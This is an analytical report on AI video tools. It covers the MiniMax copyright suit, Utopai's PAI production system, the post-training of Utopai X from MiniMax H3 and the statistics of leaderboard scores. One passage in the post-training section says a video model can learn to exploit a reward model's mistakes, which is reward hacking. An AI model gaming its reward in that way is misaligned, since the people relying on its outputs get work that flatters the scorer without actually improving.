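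Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California on 16 September 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. Sue Chinese AI Startup MiniMax* (2025) reported. The defendants are MiniMax's Shanghai company and Nanonoble, a Singapore affiliate and the licensor of H3. The studios allege that MiniMax copied their films to train Hailuo AI, its image and video service, and that the service produces close copies of their characters on request. They also say that MiniMax used those characters in advertising that presented Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", and carried on after they complained in writing.

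MiniMax asked the court to dismiss the case. Its lawyers called the claims "entirely artificial", according to Law360's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. et al v. Minimax et al*. They argued that American courts had no authority over the companies, that the studios had not shown valid copyrights in the characters apart from the films, and that the theory of infringement was inadequate. MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) reported on 22 May that Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. had refused to dismiss the case.

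Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), a law firm's summary of the ruling, reports that the judge found enough of a connection with the United States because the defendants had applied to register MINIMAX as a trademark there. He accepted that copyright can protect a sufficiently distinctive character as well as the film it appears in. He found that sample images the studios' lawyers had generated with Hailuo were enough to make the infringement claim plausible. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss of Shanghai Xiyu Jizki Tech* (2026) notes that the order includes one of these images, a picture of R2-D2 and C-3PO from *Star Wars*. The advertising supported a further claim that MiniMax had encouraged its users to infringe.

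At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would amount to infringement if true. The case could go on to the exchange of evidence. The May decision is the latest reported ruling, and the court has not decided whether MiniMax trained on the studios' films or whether doing so was unlawful.

The studios sued over Hailuo almost a year before H3 existed, so nothing in the case so far establishes how MiniMax trained H3. MiniMax's launch post describes the examples for reference and editing tasks as "real, natural data" but doesn't name their source. H3 can reproduce other companies' property. Atlas Cloud found a recognisable Nike logo in one of MiniMax's own demonstration clips, although the prompt had asked only for the style of a sportswear website and supplied a photograph of a shoe. In October the copyright-checking company VN.ai tested 15 image and video models. Фильм Про's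 *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий* reported that H3 broke VN.ai's brand-safety standards in 55% of cases when making video from an image, which means it put a well-known character in an unsuitable scene, such as one with violence or drug use. All 15 models produced protected characters at least once without a prompt that named them. VN.ai sells checks for such problems, so it benefits from finding them.

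MiniMax kept the hosted service available worldwide, including in the United States, because it controls the servers and can scan prompts and results, block a character or suspend a customer. It can't do this when the weights run on someone else's computer. If the studios won a court order, MiniMax could change its filters but not the copies that people had already downloaded.

This explains why MiniMax treats the two differently, but it doesn't protect the hosted service from the studios, whose lawsuit is about this kind of service. The territorial limits are also hard to enforce against individuals. As one developer wrote under the Q&A, nothing really stops people in the excluded countries from downloading the weights, and "only companies will comply".

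## The new PAI and how a production runs on it (September 2026)

Utopai Studios presented the "all-new" PAI on 30 September 2026 as a single system for making feature films and series. According to the company, as reported by TV Tech, filmmakers use PAI to plan shots, develop assets, generate footage, review takes and manage revisions, while the software keeps the screenplay, characters, locations and earlier decisions connected. The company calls this stored record the production context.

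Much of this already existed. PAI had an agent in the spring, and the Canvas workspace arrived with PAI 2.0 in June. The clearest addition was Utopai X. Utopai Studios lists it beside two other video options, "Standard" and "Pro", without naming the models behind them. A production can therefore run on PAI without using Utopai X.

### From screenplay to editing program

PAI first breaks the script down into scenes, characters, locations and props, and drafts a shot list for the filmmakers to correct. An assistant director does much the same by hand on a conventional film. Mistakes at this stage affect everything that follows. If "the stranger" in scene 3 and "Daniel" in scene 40 are the same man but PAI lists them as two people, he will have a different face in each scene.

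The breakdown then appears on Canvas, where the team develops reference pictures for each character and place. Once stored, these pictures become assets the team can reuse in later shots. Large productions can put scenes and sequences on smaller canvases inside the main one.

When someone requests a shot, the agent chooses which assets to send to the video model. Utopai's product page says that Utopai X works from the whole production, including the scripts and collaborators' feedback, but this probably describes the agent and the model together. If Utopai's further training didn't change MiniMax H3's limits on reference files, the agent can send only nine images and a few short clips for each shot. A dinner scene with six characters could use all nine images on six character sheets, a picture of the room and pictures of two props, so adding a seventh character's sheet would mean leaving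 out one of the others.

The team can compare two versions of a shot with a slider, go back to earlier results and leave comments. Only the Enterprise plan includes a formal review and approval workflow, team collaboration and custom skills. PAI keeps a "prompt ledger", a list of every generation made for a shot, which a studio can use to document how it produced the footage.

An editor can arrange the chosen clips on a timeline and adjust the pacing. The team can then export a finished video or send a rough cut to Premiere Pro or DaVinci Resolve, two standard programs for editing and finishing. Utopai describes only the transfer out of PAI, so if the editor finds in Premiere that a scene needs another take, someone presumably has to go back to PAI, generate it and export again. Utopai advertises 4K export, but its price list has Utopai X only at 1080p, with 4K as a separate upscale.

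### The agent and its skills

机器之心's *一家影视公司为什么能做出全球第二的视频模型？* (2026), a promotional article on a Chinese technology site, names three areas of engineering behind PAI: an agent with production skills, a memory of each filmmaker's preferences, and automatic evaluation of the results. Outsiders can examine the agent most closely because Utopai publishes the skills for PAI Code (formerly PAI Pro). The company says PAI Code brings PAI's filmmaking skills into other companies' coding agents, so the published files are probably close to what the web version uses. But they date from June, and the September agent may differ.

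Six skills cover scripts, images, video, voices, the grouping of material and the overall workflow. *video-compose* sorts requests into seven types, such as animating a picture or extending a clip, and specifies which references the agent should attach to each. It also lists defaults that an agent would otherwise tend to override. For example, an agent asked for a trailer might leave out the sound, assuming an editor will add it later, so the instructions keep sound on unless the user asks for silence.

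The software enforces some of these rules. For example, it blocks any video request that the agent fails to run in the background. Other rules seem to depend on the agent following written instructions. The image skill calls it "non-negotiable" to check whether a character will appear in video before choosing the type of reference picture, but a language model can still skip the check. The files document the procedure well but contain little information about how reliable it is. Utopai has not published how often the agent picks the right references over a long project.

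### Two kinds of memory

One kind of memory is the project record. In PAI Code, this is the file that links each clip to the items it came from. Software has kept records like this for decades, so there is little reason to doubt that this part works.

The other kind of memory covers taste. According to 机器之心, PAI accumulates a director's aesthetic preferences and a team's past choices, so the director has less to explain each time. *10亿美金估值！好莱坞老炮为何集体投奔这家“AI原生影视公司”？* (复制人写手, 2026), published the same day, describes this as a longer-term aim. This more cautious account is easier to believe, because Utopai's product page promises only that PAI will remember a project's story, characters, style and past decisions, which is much less than learning what a director likes.

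Storing that a director rejected take 3 is easy, but concluding that the director dislikes strong backlight is a guess, since the real problem may have been the actor's smile. A preference inferred from a thriller could also be wrong for the children's film that follows. Filmmakers would need to be able to see and delete such guesses, and Utopai has not explained how they would do this.

Utopai can also train its models on customers' work. Utopai Studios' *Frequently asked questions* says that the current terms allow training on both inputs and outputs, and advises users to read them before uploading confidential material. The company offers private deployment to customers who want to keep control of their data, which may matter more to a studio with an unreleased screenplay than anything the agent can do.

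### Checking the results

机器之心 describes an automatic evaluation framework that would measure how well the agent's decisions and results fit the creator's intent. Utopai would use it to choose models and skills and to detect updates that make PAI worse. The article gives no scores or test method.

Some of this is feasible. Software can compare a face with a character sheet, or transcribe the dialogue and compare it with the script. Even an imperfect checker would save a lot of work. Take the invented error rates from earlier, with about 115 faulty shots in a film of 1,200. If a checker caught 90% of the faulty shots and wrongly flagged 5% of the good ones, it would flag

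$$0.90\times 115 + 0.05\times 1{,}085 \approx 104 + 54 = 158$$

shots. People could concentrate on those 158, though about a dozen faulty shots would still get through.

Intent is much harder to check. In a post from late May, Utopai Studios wrote that what makes a frame or a transition feel right is subjective and "not programmatically verifiable". A checker can confirm that a coat is red, but whether a pause lasts too long depends on the scene and the director.

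Utopai Studios' PAI Code page nevertheless claims that every frame is "planned, critiqued, and iterated before you see it". The main video instructions don't include a step where the agent inspects a finished clip, and they forbid the agent to retry a failed request on its own. Utopai may run checks on its servers that users don't see, but the only checks it documents are done by people. Its FAQ tells users to review each result.

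In November Utopai appointed Hans Ku, a former Disney AI executive, as chief product officer. According to ifanr's *前迪士尼 AI 高管出任 CPO，Utopai Studios 技术布局再提速* (2026), Ku oversees product, engineering and research, and so is now largely responsible for the unfinished parts of PAI.

### Changing the light in one shot

Utopai has promoted this kind of revision since the first public version of PAI. Utopai Studios' *The Professional’s Guide to AI Video Directability* gives the example of moving the key light (the main light on the subject) to the left while keeping the mood. The published skills show roughly how PAI would handle a similar request.

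Suppose a director has approved a character and a kitchen set in daylight, and now wants shot 14 in low evening sun. The team has to generate the shot again, because evening sun moves the shadows and changes which side of the face is bright. If the shot only had to be darker or warmer, a colourist could adjust it in DaVinci Resolve without changing anything else.

The agent first retrieves the approved clip, the character sheet, the picture of the kitchen and the script for that shot. It then needs a picture of the same kitchen in the evening. Utopai Studios' image instructions treat this as an edit, so the prompt should name the change and tell the model to preserve everything else. They warn against describing the whole picture again because the character's identity then drifts. If the evening picture looks wrong, rejecting it costs the director much less than rejecting a video clip would.

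For the video, the agent attaches the old clip as a guide to the movement and camera work, the character sheet to keep the face consistent, and the evening picture. It should leave out the daylight picture, which would contradict the request. PAI Code then drafts the request with its price and waits for the user to approve it.

When a director asks only for new light, the character, set and performance should stay the same, but PAI can't lock them because the model regenerates the entire shot. It also generates new sound by default, so the delivery of the dialogue may change. An editor could keep the original soundtrack if the lips still match it. Utopai's FAQ suggests refining one element at a time, which is sensible here because any change to the other elements is then a mistake.

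The next problem is finding the other shots that have to change. Suppose the kitchen also appears in these three:

| Shot | How the team made it | Link to the old shot 14 | Light it now needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, same scene | Continued from shot 14 | Yes | Evening |
| 16, same scene | Generated separately from the kitchen picture | No | Evening |
| 30, next morning | Generated separately from the kitchen picture | No | Daylight |

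The links record how the team made each clip, but continuity depends on when the shot takes place in the story. If PAI follows the links from shot 14, it finds shot 15 but misses shot 16. If it instead updates every shot that used the kitchen picture, it finds shot 16 but also ruins shot 30.

PAI could get that information from the screenplay, where scene headings usually include the time of day. The heading for this scene would also need to change from day to evening, or the next shot generated might be in daylight again. Utopai has not said whether PAI reads or updates these headings. When it introduced PAI Pro, it promised only that the surrounding sequence stays coherent after a lighting change.

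Changing the camera angle makes the check even harder. 毒眸's *Disney来了新对手？* (2026) points out that the light and the spatial relationships have to change when a director moves the camera. If shot 16 looks back across the kitchen from the other side, the sun that lit the actor's face in shot 14 should now come from behind. A single evening picture doesn't show the model what that looks like.

复制人写手 reports a related job on the film *Half Moon*. The crew filmed actors in a swimming pool for a scene set in open water at dusk, then used PAI to remove the pool's edges, extend the water and match the light. This is the closest published example from a real production, but it started from filmed performances, and the article doesn't report how many attempts the shot took or how much artists corrected by hand.

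People still have to decide whether the evening light suits the story, which version to use, and whether a small mismatch in shot 16 is worth paying to fix. Cecilia Shen, Utopai's chief executive, similarly says that PAI proposes, organises and carries out options, while the creators choose among them and are responsible for the finished work.

### Whether the context layer sets PAI apart

Utopai argued in May that video models were becoming interchangeable, and that planning and memory would distinguish PAI from other tools. Four months later, it advertised the new PAI partly by citing a video model's ranking. That ranking doesn't show whether planning and memory distinguish PAI, because voters judge individual clips and never see whether one shot matches another.

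Other companies were selling similar systems by then. Foundry has supplied software to visual effects and animation studios for more than 30 years. In February 2026 it acquired Griptape, a platform for coordinating AI models and tools. It has since introduced an enterprise version and wants Griptape to become the foundation of studios' AI work. Foundry has an advantage because many studios already finish their shots with its software, while Utopai has to persuade them to move much of a production into PAI and export it at the end.

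Iyuno, best known for subtitling and dubbing, makes a claim even closer to Utopai's. AAP's *Iyuno Details the Architecture Behind CLOE, a Multi-Agent AI System*, a company release, describes a system that analyzes dialogue, pictures and sound to track relationships and plot, then stores the results for later use. "At scale, content breaks when understanding resets," says Iyuno's chief executive, David Lee. CLOE probably works mostly with existing material, while PAI helps create new material, but both companies say persistent memory solves the problem of consistency.

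A stored project record and an agent that uses it are therefore not unique to PAI. PAI combines them with script breakdown, its own adapted video model and a timeline, which may well be convenient. The combination may also be fairly easy to copy, because PAI Code runs on Anthropic's or OpenAI's coding agents and much of its filmmaking knowledge is in text files that a competitor could write.

Utopai's better argument is that it makes films with its own tools. Mo gives the example of the difficulty of keeping an approved composition after changing the action, which filmmakers at Utopai can raise directly with the developers. Years of such feedback would be hard for a competitor to reproduce. However, Utopai Studios still lists all five of its featured titles as in production, so PAI has not yet been through this process to the end of any of them.

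A fairly simple direct test would have one team make a ten-page scene in PAI while an equally skilled team used the same video model with an ordinary folder of reference pictures. Both would then make the same late changes, including new lighting in one shot. The test would measure the hours of work, the number of paid generations and the continuity errors left at the end. Utopai has published no such comparison. It does claim 91% lower production costs per asset in Utopai Studios' *長編ストーリーテリングのためのオーケストレーション エンジン*, but that saving depends heavily on the type of asset and on what the studio would otherwise have paid.

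Accounts from users don't fill the gap. The same page quotes the basketball players James Harden and Carmelo Anthony, who both work with Utopai. Harden is enthusiastic about a short cartoon of his beard, but that is little evidence of continuity in a feature. The most detailed account is *From Screenplay to Cinema* by Antoine Tardif, founder of the technology site Unite.AI, who tried the spring version with part of a screenplay. He found that PAI identified the characters, drew up a storyboard and turned it into a video with a single command. He wrote that characters stayed recognisable between scenes, but he did not count errors or describe changing one shot and checking the rest.

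Utopai has reposted the article, which is mostly favourable. Tardif's main complaint was that PAI couldn't read Final Draft or Fountain files, two common screenplay formats, so the script had to go in as a simpler file. Both formats can mark scene headings, characters and dialogue separately, which is much of what PAI has to work out before it can plan a shot.

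## Utopai X, its training and its leaderboard rank (September 2026)

Utopai Studios has published very little about how it turned MiniMax H3 into Utopai X. 南阳新闻广播's *全球最大独立AI原生影视Utopai Studios 跻身文生权威榜单全球第二* (2026), a promotional text from 2 October, calls Utopai X a "custom" model and says PAI's video generation is based on MiniMax, but does not mention H3.

Utopai wanted to improve reflections, caustics (the bright patterns light makes after passing through water or glass), "world understanding" and spatial consistency, according to TV Tech. Mo adds that the company wanted more of the footage to be usable, so that filmmakers would spend less time generating and sorting clips. According to 机器之心, feedback from the studio's roughly 20 projects also goes into the model. Utopai has not disclosed its training footage, training method or how much computing it used.

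Utopai also hasn't said whether it trained FL2VA, the version of H3 that can work from text alone, or Ref2VA, the version that takes references. The leaderboard that made Utopai X known uses only text prompts, while PAI is supposed to attach character sheets and earlier clips to most shots. If Utopai trained only FL2VA, the improvement that voters saw might not carry over to those shots.

MiniMax released H3's weights on 3 August, 58 days before Utopai X launched. Unless MiniMax gave Utopai early access, the studio had less than two months to train the model, test it and get it running. That is enough time for a moderate amount of further training, especially if Utopai had its footage and captions ready.

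钛媒体's *谁在捧杀Utopai X？*, an opinion piece on the site known in English as TMTPost, guesses that the training cost at least a million dollars or so, but has no figures from the company. It also compares Utopai X's price with that of MiniMax's H3. Utopai X costs 93 credits per second, and PAI's $15 monthly entry subscription includes 1,000 credits, enough for less than 11 seconds of video. That is $83.70 per minute, about 17 times the $4.80 MiniMax charges for H3. The difference also pays for PAI's other software and Utopai's margin, so it reveals little about the cost of training.

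### Ways to post-train a video model

Developers use several methods to post-train video models, and often combine them. Utopai's own methods are unknown, so the descriptions here cover general practice.

The simplest method, fine-tuning, continues the original training on a smaller set of chosen clips. If the clips are good shots of water and glass, the model should get better at generating them. It also picks up whatever else the clips have in common. If most of them were filmed at dusk, the model will tend to produce dusk scenes, unless the captions mention dusk and the model can connect the word with the light. The model may also lose abilities that the new clips don't exercise, such as drawing cartoons.

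Changing all 33 billion parameters takes a lot of memory, so many developers train a small adapter instead. In the most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the original weights stay fixed and the developer trains a correction to them:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

$W$ is one of the model's grids of weights, with $d$ rows and $d$ columns. $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. With $d = 5{,}000$ and $r = 32$, $W$ contains 25 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together contain 320,000, or 1.3% as many. A LoRA is therefore a small file that users can add to the base model or remove. *There is no god tier video model but there is something better*, an article from the venture capital firm a16z, describes an "ecosystem" of LoRAs for the Wan models, each for a particular style, movement or effect.

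Fine-tuning, with or without an adapter, needs examples of what the developer wants. It is often easier to get people to compare two imperfect clips. In direct preference optimisation, someone picks the better of two clips made from the same prompt. Let $g(w)$ be the amount by which training has reduced the model's prediction error on the winning clip, compared with the original model, and $g(l)$ the same for the losing clip. The training then minimises

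$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(g(w)-g(l))}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the model responds to each comparison. The value falls as the model improves more on the winner than on the loser. A film studio produces such pairs all the time, because most approved takes have rejected ones beside them. It would have to sort them first, though, since a director may reject a perfectly good clip because the story has changed.

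In reward-based training, the developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict people's judgements. The video model generates several clips for each prompt, and the reward model scores them. If four clips score 2, 5, 6 and 7, the average is 5, so the training makes clips like the first less likely and clips like the last two more likely. The video model can improve without new footage, but generating new clips for every round takes a lot of computing power. The video model can also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model slightly overrates strong contrast, the video model may end up exaggerating contrast in every shot.

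Preference and reward training both optimize a model for what people prefer, which is also what a blind-vote leaderboard measures. A model can therefore rise on such a leaderboard by learning a look that voters like, without getting better at keeping a character consistent.

The result depends on the base model, whatever the method. 钛媒体 argues that an improvement in MiniMax's next model could wipe out Utopai's gains. It mentions two research methods for moving such training to another model. TransFusion, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, rearranges weights so that changes made to an old base model fit a new version. LoRA-X transfers adapters between models. Both could lose some of the benefit, and moving to a differently built model such as Wan would be harder than moving to a new H3. Utopai could still use its footage, captions and comparisons to train a new base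 model, so it would have to pay for the computing again but wouldn't have to repeat all the preparation.

### Who votes, and how votes become scores

The number that Utopai advertised comes from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard for making video with sound from a text prompt. According to its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, only votes from "validated private evaluators" count. Anyone can vote on Artificial Analysis's website, but those votes don't affect the video rankings. 机器之心 describes the voters as independent viewers from around the world, perhaps because the leaderboard still described its rankings as based on "blind user votes" in June. A private panel makes it harder for a company's fans or staff to influence the result. The methodology doesn't describe the evaluators' backgrounds, so it's unclear whether any of them work in film.

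The December text of the methodology covers version 2.1 of the leaderboard, but Utopai X entered under version 2.0, which used the same prompts. Each evaluator gets two clips that different models made from the same prompt, without the models' names. The clips normally last 10 seconds, at up to 1080p, and play at full size in a single player that lets the evaluator switch between them. Artificial Analysis evens out their loudness, asks evaluators to wear headphones and accepts a vote only after each clip has played for at least eight seconds. About one matchup in five is a check with an obvious answer, and the company discards all votes from a session that fails these checks.

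Evaluators also see short hints about what to look for, such as the lighting or the lip movements. These hints make their votes a little more focused than a casual viewer's would be, and so probably more useful to professionals.

Artificial Analysis fits all the votes at once with a Bradley–Terry model. Each video model has a score $R$, and the predicted probability that voters prefer model A to model B is

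$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

The software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 matchups with B, and B wins 60 of 100 with C. The scores in each pair are then about 70 points apart, so A should be 141 points above C and win 69% of their matchups, even if the two have never been compared. Only the gaps matter, since adding 100 points to every score changes no prediction. Artificial Analysis therefore fixes the scale by setting Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro), a model from the Chinese company Kling, at 1,000.

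### What a lead of a few points means

Utopai X had 1,150 points on 30 September, nine fewer than Alibaba's Wan 3.0. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 followed with 1,146, and H3, the model Utopai had started from, had 1,136. For Utopai X against H3, the formula gives

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-14/400}} \approx 0.520.$$

In 100 matchups, voters would be expected to choose Utopai X 52 times and H3 48 times.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Higher model preferred | Direct votes needed to confirm it |
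|---|---|---|---|
| Utopai X over H3 | 14 | 52.0% | about 2,400 |
| Wan 3.0 over Utopai X | 9 | 51.3% | about 5,700 |
| Utopai X over Seedance 2.5 | 4 | 50.6% | about 29,000 |

The last column gives the number of votes between those two models needed for the 95% confidence interval to exclude 50%, assuming the predicted percentage is exactly right. This is approximately $(0.98/(P-0.5))^2$, where $P$ is the predicted percentage written as a fraction. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* records that H3 had 8,225 votes against all its opponents combined by late November. The Bradley–Terry model also uses indirect comparisons, so it can work with fewer direct votes, but a four-point gap is still very hard to confirm.

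Coverage of the launch gives no confidence interval for Utopai X, but other models' intervals give a fair idea of it. In June, most models on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* had roughly 4,000 to 8,000 votes each and intervals of about ±9 or ±10, while a newcomer with 1,295 votes had ±13. In August, the leaders on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* had intervals of ±7 to ±9.

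As a rough rule, two scores are distinguishable if the gap between them is larger than their intervals combined, with the combination calculated as a square root of squares. If Utopai X and H3 each had ±9, this would be

$$\sqrt{9^2+9^2} \approx 12.7,$$

and the 14-point gap would just pass. The gaps of nine and four points would not. If Utopai X had a newcomer's ±13, even its lead over H3 would fall slightly short.

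Artificial Analysis has since changed its method so that each model's interval also includes the uncertainty in every other model's score. Intervals on the text-to-video leaderboard are now around ±13 or ±14 for the open models, too wide for any of the three gaps to separate the models reliably. In late October, the top six models on the image-to-video leaderboard were within 15 points of each other, and Artificial Analysis estimated that any of them could be first. Utopai X, ranked second, is therefore best described as one of a leading group of at least four models.

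Some of the difference between Utopai X and H3 may also come from factors other than post-training. Artificial Analysis allows automatic prompt rewriting if the developer recommends it, and generally uses each service's default number of generation steps. Prompt rewriting matters a lot for H3, so Utopai could have gained points from a better rewriter. Artificial Analysis now lists H3 at 768p and never enlarges clips, while Utopai sells Utopai X at 1080p. If the models competed at those resolutions in September, voters may sometimes have chosen the sharper picture. A test of both models with the same prompts, steps and resolution would settle this, but Utopai has not published one.

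### Results by category

Artificial Analysis sorts its prompts by capability and by use. Among the ten capabilities, Utopai X ranked first in physics and audio synchronisation, and second in lighting and materials and in camera control. 机器之心 reports that Utopai X beat H3 in seven of the ten, by especially large margins in physics, audio synchronisation and camera control.

These results are much less certain than the overall score. Artificial Analysis divides its matchups evenly among the capabilities, so each gets about a tenth of the votes. The interval grows with the square root of that reduction, so an overall ±9 becomes

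$$9\times\sqrt{10} \approx 28$$

points. A model could lead another by 28 points, and win 54% of their matchups, and the result would still be within the uncertainty for either score alone. There are also only about 100 prompts for each capability. If one model happens to make a splendid clip for a physics prompt, it can collect several votes for the same success. Artificial Analysis treats votes as independent and acknowledges that its intervals may be slightly too narrow as a result.

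Chance alone could produce much of this pattern. If Utopai X and H3 were equally good at everything and the categories were independent, Utopai X would lead H3 in at least seven of the ten about 17% of the time. If the four leading models were equal and no other model competed with them, each would come first in 2.5 categories on average, and Utopai X came first in two.

The overall score also limits how large the reported leaps can be. With equal numbers of matchups in each category, the 14-point lead over H3 is roughly the average of ten category leads, so those leads total about 140 points. If Utopai X led H3 by 40 points in each of the three areas that 机器之心 singles out, its leads in the other seven would total only about 20 points. A 40-point lead would mean winning 55.7% of matchups with H3, a useful but modest advantage.

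The coverage doesn't include ranks for the other six capabilities: complex composition, human anatomy, several scenes and narrative, text in the picture, consistency over space and time, and dialogue with lip movements. Most of these are important in film, and consistency over space and time is the closest category to spatial consistency, which Utopai advertised as one of the model's strengths. The coverage also omits Utopai X's rank in "Live-Action Film", one of Artificial Analysis's ten uses, which would be more relevant to a studio than the overall rank.

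The styles of the prompts may also have helped. Most ask for photorealistic video, so a model that improved at live action and got worse at cartoons could still gain points. Such a model might suit *Half Moon*, Utopai's live-action drama, but not its animated feature.

### Why August's scores look higher

H3's score on the text-to-video leaderboard fell from about 1,230 points in August to 1,136 at the end of September because Artificial Analysis rebuilt the leaderboard and changed its fixed point, not because the model got worse. Pinggy's *AI video generation* explains the change in its comparison of video models.

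The old leaderboard fixed Seedance 1.5 pro's score at 1,000, and Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) had 1,093 on it in June. The new leaderboard fixes Kling's score at 1,000. Subtracting the 93-point difference from H3's August score of 1,230 gives 1,137, almost exactly its September score. The match is partly luck, because the prompts and competing models also changed and Kling's old score may have moved after June. But the calculation shows that most of the apparent fall in H3's score comes from changing which model is fixed at 1,000. Anyone who compared Utopai X's 1,150 with H3's August score would wrongly conclude that the further training had made H3 much worse.

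In two months, a model's score on the new scale can also change by more than the 14-point lead. By late November, H3 had risen 23 points since September, to 1,159 ±13. Kling was still at 1,000, but Artificial Analysis had removed a few models, changed its calculation and collected more votes. Utopai X may have risen for the same reasons, so H3 hasn't necessarily overtaken it.

### Other models made from H3

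The model-hosting company fal also adapted H3 and released H3 Max in August. Utopai X ranked above it in September. Two other models, Pika H3 Flex and Video Rebirth's Hyperflow H3, also have H3 in their names, and their weights are open. The scores below come from the late-November text-to-video leaderboard and two Artificial Analysis image-to-video leaderboards, *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* from 26 October and its successor, *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*.

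| Model | Task | Its score | H3's score at the same time | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utopai X | Text to video | 1,150 | 1,136 | $83.70 (PAI entry plan) |
| Pika H3 Flex | Text to video | 1,124 ±14 | 1,159 ±13 | $2.10 |
| H3 Max | Image to video | 1,125 ±17 | 1,140 ±16 | $5.76 |
| Hyperflow H3 | Image to video | 1,120 ±14 | 1,133 ±15 | $9.00 |

Only Utopai X scored higher than H3. Pika's version costs less than half as much as H3 and may have given up some quality for that price, so the comparison isn't quite fair to it. H3 Max and Hyperflow H3 scored too close to H3 to call them worse. Still, these three results suggest that further training doesn't automatically raise H3's score, which makes it somewhat more likely that Utopai's small improvement is real.

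### The rank since September and the image-to-video leaderboard

Pinggy still listed Utopai X second around 12 October, behind Wan 3.0 and ahead of Seedance 2.5 and H3. Its rank in December is uncertain. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) summarises a ranking from 13 November with at least one open model in the top three. That model is probably H3, which would then have passed at least one of the three models above it in October. But the ranking combined Artificial Analysis's scores with the prices developers pay, and 机器之心 says that Utopai doesn't sell Utopai X separately from PAI, so Utopai X may not have been eligible.

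Utopai X did not appear on the image-to-video leaderboard of 26 October, where each model has to animate a finished picture given as the first frame. This task is closer to how film crews work with PAI, since they approve a still of the character or set before they pay for video. H3 was first with 1,140 points, though its lead over the next five models was well within the uncertainty. Utopai may not have submitted Utopai X, or Artificial Analysis may not have finished testing it. Either way, a director who wants to animate approved stills has no public evidence that Utopai X does this better than H3.

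### What ten-second clips leave out

One of the ten capabilities on the text-to-video leaderboard includes keeping a character's identity consistent from shot to shot. But the model generates all the shots together in one ten-second clip, which is easier than matching clips made separately, sometimes weeks apart.

Evaluators also pick the better of two clips even if both are unusable, so the score doesn't predict how many attempts a shot will take. Raising the share of usable clips from one in three to one in two would cut the average number of attempts per shot from three to two, and the cost of generation by a third. Utopai said it was after this kind of improvement, but a production would have to count accepted and rejected takes to measure it. Artificial Analysis also doesn't measure generation time for models with sound, so the leaderboard doesn't show how long the extra attempts would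 take.

Artificial Analysis has a separate leaderboard for video editing, a task closer to a director's revisions. The model receives an existing clip and an instruction, and should change only what the instruction mentions. The twelve kinds of edit include relighting a scene, replacing an object, redirecting the camera and redubbing speech. H3 led this leaderboard in August, but Utopai has announced no result there for Utopai X. In the latest version, Artificial Analysis dropped the nine prompts that asked models to extend a scene, because this creates new footage instead of editing the old. PAI Code's instructions use scene extension to join one segment to the next.

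## The dispute over whose model it is (October 2026)

Artificial Analysis listed the new model as "Utopai X (based on MiniMax H3)". But in its launch coverage on 30 September, TV Tech introduced Utopai X as the studio's own video generation model and repeated the company's claim that no other US-based company had a model ranked as high. Chinese outlets soon called it 自研 ("self-developed").

Some of them called the model "self-developed" in articles that also named the base model. Mo used the term twice on 3 October, and reported in the same piece that Utopai had made the model by training H3 further. Three days later 机器之心 called Utopai X a "self-developed custom model" and then described it as deeply customised post-training on H3. Both articles gave the facts, but a reader who skimmed them could have concluded that a film studio had built a leading video model from scratch.

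The claim about US companies is literally true because Utopai is a US company. 机器之心 shortened it to "first in America", which sounds more like a claim about where the technology came from.

Utopai's own disclosure is hard to date. On 2 October 南阳新闻广播, a city radio station's account, posted promotional text stating that PAI's video generation builds on MiniMax. The text reads like company copy, but Utopai didn't sign it. The leaderboard label probably came from Utopai too, since Artificial Analysis would have had trouble identifying the base model from the clips alone. By 3 November 毒眸 called PAI self-developed and Utopai X a model customised from H3. There would have been little to dispute if everyone had used that wording from the start.

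Pika, fal and Video Rebirth avoided the problem by keeping "H3" in the names of their versions, while the name "Utopai X" does not identify the base model.

Post-training changes a model's weights, so the result is

$$W_{\text{Utopai X}} = W_{\text{H3}} + \Delta,$$

where MiniMax produced $W_{\text{H3}}$ and Utopai produced the change $\Delta$. H3's licence lets developers own the models they make this way. "Utopai's model" is therefore a reasonable description of ownership and a poor one of origin.

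The distinction also affects the scope of Utopai's April promise not to train its models on copyrighted material. If Utopai X fully counts as one of its models, the promise covers H3's original training data, which only MiniMax can vouch for. If the promise covers only $\Delta$, it is much less useful to a studio worried about lawsuits.

### How long the advantage can last

钛媒体 published the main critique on 7 October. The author, writing as 针尖, said that presenting a post-trained model as an independent one was a public relations disaster, and mostly blamed the Chinese media. 针尖 claimed that almost 90% of reports had ignored the label on the leaderboard, by accident or on purpose, but gave no count. 针尖 also asked whether Utopai was like Qualcomm, whose Snapdragon phone chips build on Arm's designs, or a trap for Chinese investors. The article gives no evidence of a trap and judges Utopai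 "not that good, but definitely not bad".

针尖 accepts the 14-point gain over H3 as a real improvement, enough to lift a model from the top five to the top three, and asks what it cost. Accepting the gain as real is generous to Utopai, since a 14-point lead means winning 52 matchups in 100 and the uncertainty may be as large as the lead. 针尖 gives a hypothetical in which Utopai spends $1 million to get from 1,136 to 1,150 points and MiniMax's next model then scores 1,180. Voters would prefer the MiniMax model to Utopai X about 54% of the time, and Utopai would have to pay for the training again.

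That is a fair objection to treating the rank as an asset, but it is weaker on cost, because 针尖 also estimates that training a world-class video model from scratch costs tens of millions of dollars. If both guesses are roughly right, Utopai joined the leading group for a few per cent of the usual price. Repeating this for every new base model could still be cheaper than building one.

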